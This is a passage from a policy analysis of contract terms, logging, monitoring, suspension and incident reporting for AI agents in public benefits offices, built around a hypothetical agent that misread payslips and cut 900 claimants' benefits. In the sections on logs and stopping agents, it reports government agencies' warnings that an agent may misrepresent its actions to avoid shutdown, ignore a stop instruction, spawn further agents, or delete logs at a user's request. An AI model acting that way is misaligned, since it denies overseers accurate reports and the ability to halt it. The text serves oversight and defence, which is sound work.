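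| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles, or a signed assurance | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing the AI after a termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier pays up to a percentage set in each contract | Supplier pays up to 25% of the affected order |

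The change of scope matters for the letter agent, which drafts letters for a caseworker to send. The June draft might have exempted this agent if its supplier had built it into an ordinary word processor. The final clause applies where the language model is a material feature of the product, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause also expressly names "agentic" systems, which would cover the payment agent.

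### Would the clause have helped on 3 March?

Both drafts borrowed their definition of an incident from federal cybersecurity law. That definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and violations of law or security policy. Because the agent had permission to change the records, the office would have to argue that wrongly cutting a benefit broke the law. The supplier could reply that it had only a quality problem to fix, in which case it might not have to report the error within 72 hours.

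The clause's separate requirement to report harmful changes might help more. A supplier must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially worsens the AI's performance or weakens its safeguards. If the developer had updated the model on 2 March and the supplier had noticed the damage on 4 March, the office would have heard by 11 March, a day before its staff found the error themselves. But the seven days start only when the supplier identifies the change, so a supplier that does not look for harmful changes has no duty to report the ones it misses.

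The government's right to test could fill that gap. An office could test the agent on sample payslips every night, not only before launch, to check that it still distinguishes monthly from weekly pay. GSA wrote the testing term partly to look for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called unclear (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

The log terms are of limited use for correcting errors. The supplier must keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, to help law enforcement. Even if the supplier accepted that what happened on 12 March was such an incident, it could delete the logs on 10 June. Corrections can take much longer than 90 days, as they did for some of HMRC's Child Benefit claimants.

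The June draft also required audit logs that track the processing of data "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". This protects claimants from curious staff at the supplier, but a claimant's old and new income are both government data. A log that strictly followed the rule could show that the agent edited a record at 10:14 without showing the figure it replaced. The office would need to keep the figures in its own system.

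Under both drafts, the supplier had to delete all government data, including backups, when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. The drafts also gave the government the means to export its data in standard formats. An office that dismissed its supplier on 13 March, before exporting the logs, could therefore lose much of the evidence it needed. Before giving notice of termination, the office should order the supplier in writing to keep the data.

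### What suppliers objected to

Many contractors do not own the language model inside their product. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the federal government, argues in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft made contractors responsible for things they cannot control. A large AI developer offers standard terms and will not rewrite them for one customer, so the contractor cannot make it give 30 days' warning of a new model, as the draft required, or hand over documents about how the model works. The contractor may learn of a change only from the developer's release notes.

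The association asked GSA either to excuse contractors when a developer refused to cooperate, or to negotiate with the leading developers itself and give contractors a list of approved companies. The second proposal is better for agencies, because GSA has far more bargaining power than a small software firm. The first would leave nobody responsible, since a benefits office is even further from the developer than the contractor is and usually did not choose the model.

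Contractors can also reduce the problem by running a downloadable model on their own servers. They then decide when the model changes, so they can always give notice.

The association also objected to the 72-hour deadline because contractors already report security incidents under several other schemes. It pointed out that the draft did not define AI incidents separately from cybersecurity incidents, and asked for a separate category. A separate category would also benefit claimants, and a definition that included materially wrong changes to records would cover the events of 3 March.

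The association also asked for the clause to cover only data sent directly to the language model and to exclude components that prepare the data beforehand. This would have weakened the clause, because if one of those components converted payslips into income figures, the source of an error might not be covered.

Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), an industry association, welcomed several of the June changes but considered the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nvidia argued that duties should fall on companies that handle government data, whoever made the model. GSA largely adopted this approach in the final clause. Agencies lose little by it, because a developer that publishes a model and never sees the data has no logs of what an agent did with a claimant's file.

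GSA also narrowed the reporting duty so that suppliers must report only material breaches of the clause, and it replaced an absolute duty to ensure truthful, neutral answers with "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. These concessions were sensible because no supplier can guarantee that a language model will never be wrong. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the final text was a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data.

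### United Kingdom: general procurement law and data protection

The UK has no clause equivalent to the GSA's that every department must use. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, governs how most public bodies outside Scotland choose and manage suppliers of any kind. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, the buyer must set at least three performance indicators and publish the supplier's results at least once a year. The buyer must also publish details of certain serious breaches, and it can exclude a supplier from later competitions for poor performance.

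These powers depend on what the buyer decides to measure. The payment agent would have scored perfectly on availability between 3 and 12 March. If the buyer had measured how long it took to find and correct wrong records, the supplier would have had a reason to prepare.

The Act also makes it risky to postpone the question. With some exceptions, a buyer cannot substantially change a contract after awarding it without running a new competition. An office that wanted to add a large paid service for correcting records might have to invite other bidders during an emergency.

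The Cabinet Office's procurement policy note on AI, PPN 017, gives central government buyers optional questions to ask bidders about whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. A department could learn from the answers that a service it thought people were providing uses an AI agent, but the answers do not oblige the supplier to keep logs or report errors. The AI Playbook, which is guidance, advises teams to work with commercial colleagues from the start, when terms on logging and error reporting are easiest to obtain.

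Data protection law is firmer. When a supplier handles personal data on a public body's behalf, Article 28 of the UK GDPR requires a contract with certain terms. The supplier must:

- act only on the public body's documented instructions
- provide the information needed to show that it complies, and allow audits
- help the body respond when people use their data rights, as far as possible
- return or delete the data at the end, as the body chooses
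- pass equivalent duties to any subcontractor that handles the data, and answer for its failures

People's data rights include having inaccurate data corrected. A claimant whose income the agent misread can request a correction, and the supplier must help the office respond. This duty to help reverse an error applies regardless of the office's bargaining power, but only when someone makes a request, so it would not cover the 300 people who had noticed nothing.

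### The EU's model clauses

The EU has the same data protection terms and also model contract clauses for public purchases of AI. These clauses grew out of ones that the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018. The Public Buyers Community, a network that the European Commission supports, published the current version in March 2025 to match the AI Act. It has one set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. Both are voluntary and have force only if a public body attaches them to a contract.

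The high-risk clauses turn the Act's technical requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier must build the system to record events automatically, retain the logs it controls, and let the public body audit its compliance. It must also help explain how the system reached a result about a particular person, including the main factors behind it. After 3 March, an explanation that gave a claimant's income as 1,300 a week would expose the mistake immediately.

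A supplier that has reason to think its AI system breaches the clauses must immediately correct the system and inform the public body. A supplier could therefore comply fully by fixing the payslip reader and notifying the office, even if all 1,200 records stayed wrong.

The clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed its high-risk rules, because a benefits office can use them to obtain many of the protections that the Act does not yet require. The supplier may charge more or refuse, and a small municipality will have less success than a national ministry. The clauses leave liability, intellectual property and payment to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that negotiates nothing else may have good logs but no way to recover its costs.

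### How the terms compare

| | US: GSA clause | UK: general law | EU: high-risk model clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | 72 hours for security incidents, in both drafts | Personal data breaches without undue delay; other incidents only if the contract covers them | Supplier informs the body when it corrects a breach of the clauses |
| Log access | Government owns the logs; 90 days' preservation after a security incident, in both drafts | Information and audits needed to show data protection compliance | Automatic logging, retention and audit |
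| Notice of model change | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change | Only if the contract requires it | Updated documentation after a substantial change |
| Duty to help with rollback | None in either draft | Help with people's requests to correct their data | Correction of the system and explanation of individual results, but not restoration of records |
| Exit and portability | Export in standard formats, then deletion, in both drafts | Return or deletion of personal data | Handover of the public body's data sets |
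| Liability | Cost of removing the AI, up to 25% of the affected order | Left mostly to the contract | Left to the rest of the contract |

The EU column shows only what the model clauses add. EU data protection law gives public bodies there the same help with correction requests as UK public bodies get.

### Who has to help reverse the agent's actions?

Neither GSA draft required a supplier to help restore records, repay anyone or send correction letters. In an incident notice, a supplier had to describe the immediate steps it had taken and say when it expected to resolve the problem, but it could regard a security incident as resolved once it had fixed the vulnerability. Will and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe no change in the final clause that adds a duty to reverse an agent's actions. The closest change they describe requires suppliers to provide guidance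 and technical capability where meeting the clause depends on how an agency sets up the AI.

The liability term also does not cover the cost of correcting the agency's records. On an order worth $4 million, the supplier would pay at most $1 million towards removing the AI, and nothing under that term for sending 900 correction letters or checking thousands of records. An agency might recover those costs under ordinary contract law, but it would have to prove that the supplier had broken a promise, which is harder if the contract promised only "reasonable efforts".

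Suppliers have a fair argument against an unlimited rollback duty. The public body decides what access an agent has and whether a person approves its actions, and only the body can lawfully decide what a claimant should receive. A supplier that rewrote benefit records by itself could cause a second incident.

A narrower duty would avoid this problem. The contract could give the supplier, say, two working days to list every action its agent took in a given period, and require it to keep the logs until the public body confirms that it has finished its corrections. The supplier would also provide staff to help identify the affected cases, free of charge if its own product caused the error. The public body would still decide on each correction. None of the US, UK or EU texts prevents a buyer from asking for these terms, but an office that relies on the standard wording will not get them.

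## Monitoring an agent and switching it off

A contract can give a benefits office the right to see its agent's logs, but errors will be caught sooner only if a person or an automatic check monitors those logs. In the hypothetical case, staff took nine days to notice 1,200 wrong incomes, though a good log would have recorded them all on the first day. Once someone notices an error, the office needs a way to stop the agent and enough staff to take over its work.

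### What a log must contain

To reconstruct a single action, such as the change to one claimant's income, an office needs six details.

| Detail | Example from 3 March | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Payment agent, with its model version | Separates the agent's changes from those of caseworkers |
| Tool call | "Update income", successful | Shows what the agent did, whatever it had planned |
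| Input | February payslip: 1,300, monthly | Shows what the agent was reading |
| Record before and after | 1,300 a month; 1,300 a week | Lets staff find the error and put the old figure back |
| Approval | None | Shows whether a person agreed to the change, and who |
| Time | 10:14 | Shows which later changes relied on this one |

The Government of Canada asks departments to log most of this and to give each agent its own ID. If an agent works through a caseworker's login, the log will attribute all 1,200 changes to that caseworker. Michigan avoided this problem by labelling automatic changes as "batch" in its log.

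The Canadian advice tells departments to record the type of information the agent submitted in each tool call, and to record the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. A log of types would leave out the income figures, as would the logs in GSA's June draft. A benefits office has good reason to record the values, but the log then becomes a second copy of people's financial details and needs the same protection as the first.

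Reconstructing what happened is harder when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a case in which one agent plans a payment or a record update, another retrieves the information and a third carries out the change. If each agent keeps a separate log, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused an error. The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, with the results of each tool call in human-readable form.

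They also warn that agents' logs can become enormous and repetitive, because an agent produces long chains of intermediate text. The six details in the table take up little space, so an office could keep them for years and discard the intermediate text sooner.

Some of that text may explain why the agent acted. The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which the Digital Transformation Agency added in June 2026, requires agencies to be able to explain how an agent reaches decisions and suggests capturing the model's step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning is weaker evidence than a record of the change itself, since a model can give an explanation that does not match what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking agents' own reports against system logs. The figures before and after a change should therefore come from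 the benefits database, not from the agent's account.

The addendum also requires agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them alone over many steps. The Digital Transformation Agency wants records that connect that person's responsibility to the agent's actions. A log with agent IDs can do this if the office also keeps a list of which official answers for each ID.

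### Why the agent must not control its log

An agent can destroy evidence without intending to hide it. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access so it can install security patches. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. In a benefits office, an agent told to remove duplicate entries could similarly delete the earlier of two income records, which might be the correct one.

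The agencies also note that some AI systems have given false information, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. They recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. The Canadian guide likewise calls for keeping logs in a system that the agent cannot change.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. Logs should be immutable where possible, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The advice is provisional while the NCSC works on formal guidance, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports.

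A log that cannot be altered can still be misleading. If an attacker takes over a component that a trusted agent uses, the log will show ordinary-looking actions under the agent's name. The log identifies which identity made a change, but someone still has to check whether the change was right.

### How long the logs must last

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the EU's rules. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the log must include the times of use and the people who verified a match. It has no such list for benefits systems,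 so a provider could argue that its log complies without showing the figures before and after each change.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Data protection law may limit how long they can keep personal details. An office that keeps logs for only six months could delete the logs from 3 March in early September. Under Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, people were questioned about benefits paid a year or more earlier. For an agent that creates debts, an "appropriate" period should last at least as long as the office can collect the debt or the claimant can challenge it.

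The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years. Unless logs are kept longer, an investigator in the eighth year could learn how the agent was supposed to work but not what it did to a particular claimant.

US rules are looser. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to develop processes that make the monitoring of high-impact AI traceable "where possible", but it doesn't specify what logs must contain or how long agencies must keep them. The Canadian guide refers departments to their existing duties to keep records and preserve evidence for litigation.

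### Automatic alarms

OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI during use and have people review it periodically, where feasible. This monitoring must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it. In its addendum, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency writes that agencies "must" continuously monitor each agent and the whole system around it, and "should" set up a control tower, a central view of what every agent is doing. Despite the word "must", the agency describes the addendum as best-practice guidance that others are expected to apply.

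The six cyber agencies recommend automatic checks that compare an agent's behaviour with a normal baseline, and raise an alert or pause the agent if its behaviour deviates. On 3 March, a very simple check would have stopped the agent after 20 wrong records instead of 1,200. Few people's incomes quadruple overnight, so the office could have set the agent to pause once 20 recorded incomes had risen at least fourfold in a day.

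Alarms work well for errors that are large, sudden or similar to each other, but they are much less useful if an agent makes a different small mistake in one case out of every two hundred. Somebody has to read individual case files to find those mistakes.

### How quickly a random sample finds an error

Suppose an agent makes 4,000 updates a day and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, or 20 a day. Staff check 100 random updates each day. The chance that all 100 are correct is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, so staff have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one error on any given day. On average they take 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.5 days, to find the first error, by which time the agent has made about 50.

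This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, each update they check has a 0.25 per cent chance of revealing an error, and their chance of finding one on a given day falls to 22 per cent. The average wait before they find one rises to about 4.5 days, during which the agent makes about 90 errors.

| Updates checked a day | Share of errors that reviewers spot | Daily chance of a find | Average days to first find | Errors made by then |
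|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 39% | 2.5 | 50 |
| 100 | Half | 22% | 4.5 | 90 |
| 600 | All | 95% | 1.1 | 21 |
| 600 | Half | 78% | 1.3 | 26 |

Detection can take much longer than the averages. If reviewers make 100 checks a day and spot half the errors, there is still a 29 per cent chance that they will find none in the first five days.

The example assumes a constant error rate, a fresh random sample every day, same-day checking and reviewers who miss errors at random. In practice, reviewers may miss the same kind of error every time, for instance because the payslip on their screen shows the amount but not the pay period, and then more checking does not help. Finding the first error may not reveal a pattern either, since a caseworker may correct the file and treat the error as a one-off.

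An office that knows where errors are likely can find them with fewer checks than a purely random sample would need. Suppose all 20 daily errors fall among 200 people with unusual pay periods. One in ten of those updates is wrong, so 22 checks within the group have a 90 per cent chance of finding an error, provided the reviewer recognises it. The office should still keep some random checks, because its guess about the risky group may be wrong.

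Reviewers need to sample very few records to detect a large failure. If the 1,200 wrong records of 3 March had been among 4,000 updates, 30 per cent of that day's work would have been wrong. A random sample of ten updates would have had a 97 per cent chance of including at least one error. Even if reviewers spotted only half the errors they saw, they would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding one.

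### Do human reviewers catch automated errors?

Experiments suggest that people often fail to correct a machine's mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI system, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from AI. Because the work and the scores were the same, the label caused the difference. An unjustified benefit cut is also a harsh error, although caseworkers may behave differently from teachers.

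Automation bias can be very large in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 45 per cent. By that standard, reviewers who spot half of an agent's errors are doing quite well.

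The effort of correcting an AI system's output also affects whether people reject it. In another experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one tended to accept more mistakes. A caseworker who has to recalculate an award by hand after rejecting an agent's version has the same incentive to approve it.

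Errors can also get through after a reviewer has caught them. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft. Writing "human review" in a risk plan does not establish which version the reviewer sees or whether the system will use the corrected one.

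The case for human review is still strong. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that agents will always need oversight because failure is a normal part of how they work. An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. A person can also use evidence the agent never had, such as a telephone call to the claimant. In HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, experienced staff used employment records to remove some false matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

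The skill of spotting errors may fade with disuse. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that people in highly automated jobs gradually get worse at detecting errors, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. It also cites the researchers Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who consider the usual distinction between automated and human decisions too simple, because a person can be formally responsible while relying on the machine. The EU's response is modest. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, but this awareness would not give a busy caseworker more time to check for errors.

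Reviewing everything also takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes each, approving 4,000 updates a day would take 133 hours, or the full working time of about 18 people. The six cyber agencies instead advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood of harm and reversibility, and to require prior approval for the serious ones. The organisation, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. Elsewhere in the same document, the agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the payment agent altogether.

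The evidence favours review by people who have their own source of information and lose nothing by disagreeing. An office can arrange this by having caseworkers process a sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers, then comparing their answers with the agent's. The Canadian guide recommends doing such comparisons occasionally. An office can also mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' work to measure what share of the errors they catch.

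### When must a public body suspend an agent?

Suspension is the one response to a faulty agent that the US and EU rules both require outright, though for different reasons.

Under M-25-21, a US agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices. An agent can follow all of them and still misread payslips, so this duty might not apply on 12 March. OMB also requires a plan for discontinuing AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and tells agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate. It does not define that level or set a deadline. Before launch, an agency could write down its own threshold, such as suspending the agent if more than 1 per cent of sampled updates are wrong. Pilots and waivers can loosen these duties.

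The EU divides the task between provider and deployer. The provider must build a high-risk system so that its overseers can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Many wrongful benefit cuts would probably meet this test, but a single misread payslip might not.

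A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider might therefore switch off an agent that the benefits office wanted to keep running, and the office would need another way to process claims at once.

The UK has no equivalent duty in statute. The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Data protection law gives people who dispute the accuracy of their data the right to ask the public body to restrict its use while the body checks it. This could stop the agent from acting on one claimant's disputed income, but the agent would keep working on everyone else's.

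| | What triggers suspension | Who must act | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | Failure to follow the minimum practices; poor performance; risks that the agency cannot mitigate | Agency | Executive memorandum |
| EU, deployer | Reason to think that use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Public body using the system | Statute, from December 2027 for new benefits agents |
| EU, provider | Reason to think that the system breaches the Act | Provider, which may correct the system instead of disabling it | Statute, from the same date |
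| UK, NCSC advice | An incident that someone detects or reports | Organisation running the agent | Guidance |
| Canada | Unintended actions; unclear ownership; the owner's departure | Named official or delegate | Guidance |
| Australia | Emerging risks | Authorised staff | Guidance |

### Who gives the order

Canada's guide is the most practical on this question. Under its principle of "bounded autonomy", an agent has explicit limits on its data, tools and permissions, and someone must be clearly responsible for it. That person needs a designated delegate for absences. If they leave their job, the department must pause the agent, deactivate it or formally hand it over. In earlier advice, which New Business republished, the NCSC also tells organisations to decide who can stop an agent before they connect the agent to real systems.

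HMRC's Child Benefit rollout had no such person, and staff kept opening new enquiries after HMRC had learned of the problem.

The official formally responsible for an agent may not be the first to see an error. In one Canadian case study, ordinary employees have a one-click stop button, and the agent also pauses automatically if it tries to close a client's case. A benefits office could let any caseworker pause the agent but allow only the responsible official to restart it. Some pauses would be false alarms, so the official would have to decide quickly whether to restart the agent. An hour's pause does little harm, but a week's pause would leave people who had just lost their jobs waiting for a higher payment.

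### What happens to half-finished cases

The stop mechanism has to be outside the agent, as the Canadian guide recommends, because a faulty agent may not respond to an instruction to stop. Even ending the agent's own process may not be enough, because agents can start other agents to handle parts of a task. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, an agent keeps acting on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, so the agent might still be able to change records after an office withdrew its access.

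Stopping halfway can create new errors. Suppose the payment agent handles each case in four steps:

1. It records the new income.
2. It recalculates the award.
3. It sends the new amount to the payment system.
4. It puts a letter to the claimant in the print queue.

If someone stops the agent between the third and fourth steps, the claimant's payment falls and the claimant gets no letter explaining why or how to appeal. If the agent stops after the first step, the record shows the new income but still has the old award, and a later program may treat the difference as an overpayment.

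When the office switches off the agent, it needs a list of every case in progress, showing the last completed step, and a caseworker to take over each one. It should also hold back the agent's unsent letters and any payments the agent has changed that have not yet gone out. The caseworker can finish a correct change by hand or cancel a wrong one before it reaches the claimant. Restoring records that the agent had already finished is a separate job.

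An office that suspends an agent should also preserve the evidence. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies that permanently retire an agent to ensure its tools, logs and resources are "properly removed or repurposed". An office that followed this advice too literally after retiring a faulty agent could delete the log it needed to correct the agent's mistakes. The Canadian guide tells departments to archive required records first.

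### Who does the work while the agent is off

Instead of switching an agent off, an office can sometimes take away its power to change records and let it draft updates for caseworkers to approve. The six cyber agencies recommend reducing an agent's autonomy in this way after failures. This is a poor option if the fault remains, because the drafts would contain the same misreadings and reviewers might miss many of them. The office should first test the repaired agent on cases with known answers.

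While the agent is off, people have to do its work. Handling 4,000 updates a day at five minutes each would take about 44 full-time caseworkers. If the office had kept only ten, they could process 900 a day, and the backlog would grow by 3,100 every working day. A manager would then have a strong reason to leave an agent running despite doubts about it.

Ten people can still prevent the worst harm by dealing first with claimants who are about to lose money, but only if they remember how to calculate an award. The Canadian guide warns that employees who leave decisions to agents can lose the skill to make them and become slower to notice errors. A lack of experienced staff also weakened HMRC's travel-data checks.

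Regular manual work can prevent this. If the ten caseworkers processed 100 cases a day without seeing the agent's answers, it would take a little over eight hours of staff time, or about 50 minutes each. The office would get its daily sample, and all ten would stay in practice.

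## Reporting an incident: who must be told, and when

Switching the agent off on 12 March protected claimants whose files it had not yet reached. How the law classifies the event determines whether the benefits office must tell anyone outside about the 1,200 claimants whose files the agent had already changed. Legislators wrote most reporting rules with stolen data and broken networks in mind, and this incident involved neither. The payment agent had permission to change the records, used an approved tool, and sent its letters to the right addresses.

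### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that causes, directly or indirectly, at least one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) an infringement of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
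- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The misread payslips count as a malfunction. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples. It also covers indirect harm, such as when a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. An agent that only recommended benefit cuts could therefore still cause a serious incident.

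Deciding which of the four harms occurred is harder. Lost income may not count as harm to property, because the Commission mostly has damaged objects in mind. It asks whether the owner can still use the property, and expects the damage to exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. But it also mentions effects on people's livelihoods, which a claimant's lawyer could cite to argue that lost income counts. A missed payment can also harm health by contributing to a breakdown or a death, but an office could rarely establish that link within days.

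Point (b) might apply if the office kept poor logs. The European Commission treats a disruption as irreversible if it involves the loss or corruption of essential records that nobody can reliably restore, and without a log of the old incomes, the office might not be able to restore them. The disruption would also have to be serious, and the records system would have to count as critical infrastructure. The Commission also thinks that central government bodies that already report under EU cybersecurity or resilience law need to report only point (c) incidents under the AI Act.

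### When a wrong benefit cut infringes fundamental rights obligations

Point (c) is the most promising route for the 900 claimants, but the office needs to find an obligation in EU law that the cuts breached. National law usually decides how much benefit a person gets, so a wrong cut is primarily a breach of national law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably imposes such a duty. It protects a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it requires an office to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct errors without delay. One misread payslip that staff corrected the same day might not infringe this duty. Leaving 1,200 false incomes in use for nine days, with no check that could have caught them, looks much more like an infringement, and more so with each further week without corrections.

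The Act's text does not require an infringement under point (c) to be serious, although points (a), (b) and (d) all use that word. The European Commission nevertheless wants to read point (c) narrowly, so that only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale" are reportable. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action from them.

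The Commission does not say how many people must be affected for an interference to count as large-scale. Its main examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes those from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people from particular ethnic backgrounds. All three involve discrimination, and none involves benefits. A provider could say that 900 benefit cuts in one office are a local processing error, while the office could argue that 900 households losing income is a significant interference by any ordinary standard. If the Commission keeps its threshold, it should add a benefits example, because assessing eligibility for benefits is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

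The provider might also blame caseworkers who approved changes without checking them, because the Commission would exclude incidents that result from unexpected errors by a system's users. That defence looks weak, since the Commission includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and hurried approval is very easy to foresee.

None of this guidance is final. The European Commission issued the draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Some passages of the draft have empty brackets where examples should go. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still describes the accompanying reporting template as "proposed" on a page that already gives the postponed start date of 2 December 2027 for benefits systems.

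### The Article 73 deadlines

Suppose that the error happens in March 2028, when the duties apply to a new benefits agent, and that it counts as a serious incident. The sequence is then:

1. The benefits office, as deployer, immediately informs the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, which means by 13 March.
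2. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so immediately, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Counting from 12 March, the last day is 27 March.
3. If a person has died, the limit is 10 days, or 22 March. For an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure it is two days, or 14 March.
4. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

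A provider that first heard of the error on 13 March might argue that its 15 days end on 28 March. If the office cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. The Commission suggests treating a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. An office that built its own agent would have to file the report itself.

The provider can submit an incomplete report first and add to it later. This helps an office that knows on 12 March that some incomes are wrong but does not yet know how many.

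The two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which must affect people in several EU countries. A supplier might cause one by selling the same faulty payslip reader to benefits offices in three countries. Each office would see only its own errors, so the supplier would be the first to know that the problem had spread. However, the Commission's examples of the collective interests at stake are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is again unclear whether benefits are covered.

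Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files can all count. A supplier that released a corrected payslip reader on the evening of 12 March before reporting the incident could therefore break the law. It is safer to cut the agent's access to the records, preserve the faulty version and report the incident before making repairs.

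### When one company makes both the model and the agent

The 2026 amendment changed who receives some of these reports. The European Union's new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising providers of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group. Article 75(1a) requires those providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authority, under the same deadlines as before.

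For the payment agent, this makes the ownership of the model important:

| Who makes the agent | Who makes the model | Who receives the provider's report |
|---|---|---|
| A large AI developer | The same developer | AI Office |
| A specialist supplier | A separate AI developer | National authority |
| The benefits office | A separate AI developer | National authority |

The AI Office does not supervise systems related to products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, or certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Benefits systems are not among these exceptions, so the AI Office would supervise a benefits agent from a large AI developer.

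The AI Office can see the same fault in several countries at once, and it already supervises the developers of the most powerful models. But it must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm happened. If a Dutch office used an agent from a company represented in Ireland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority.

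The Dutch benefits office should still notify the Dutch authority. The European Union made the AI Office responsible for deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group, so the benefits office must still report to its national authority. A benefits office that assumed its supplier had already reported the incident could leave its own country's regulator uninformed.

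### Whether a mistaken edit is a personal data breach

Data breach law already applies in the EU and the UK. Both versions of the GDPR define a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The organisation in charge of the data must notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A contractor handling data for that organisation must tell it about a breach without undue delay.

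The agent altered personal data by accident, and the alteration put people at risk. The dispute is over the words "breach of security".

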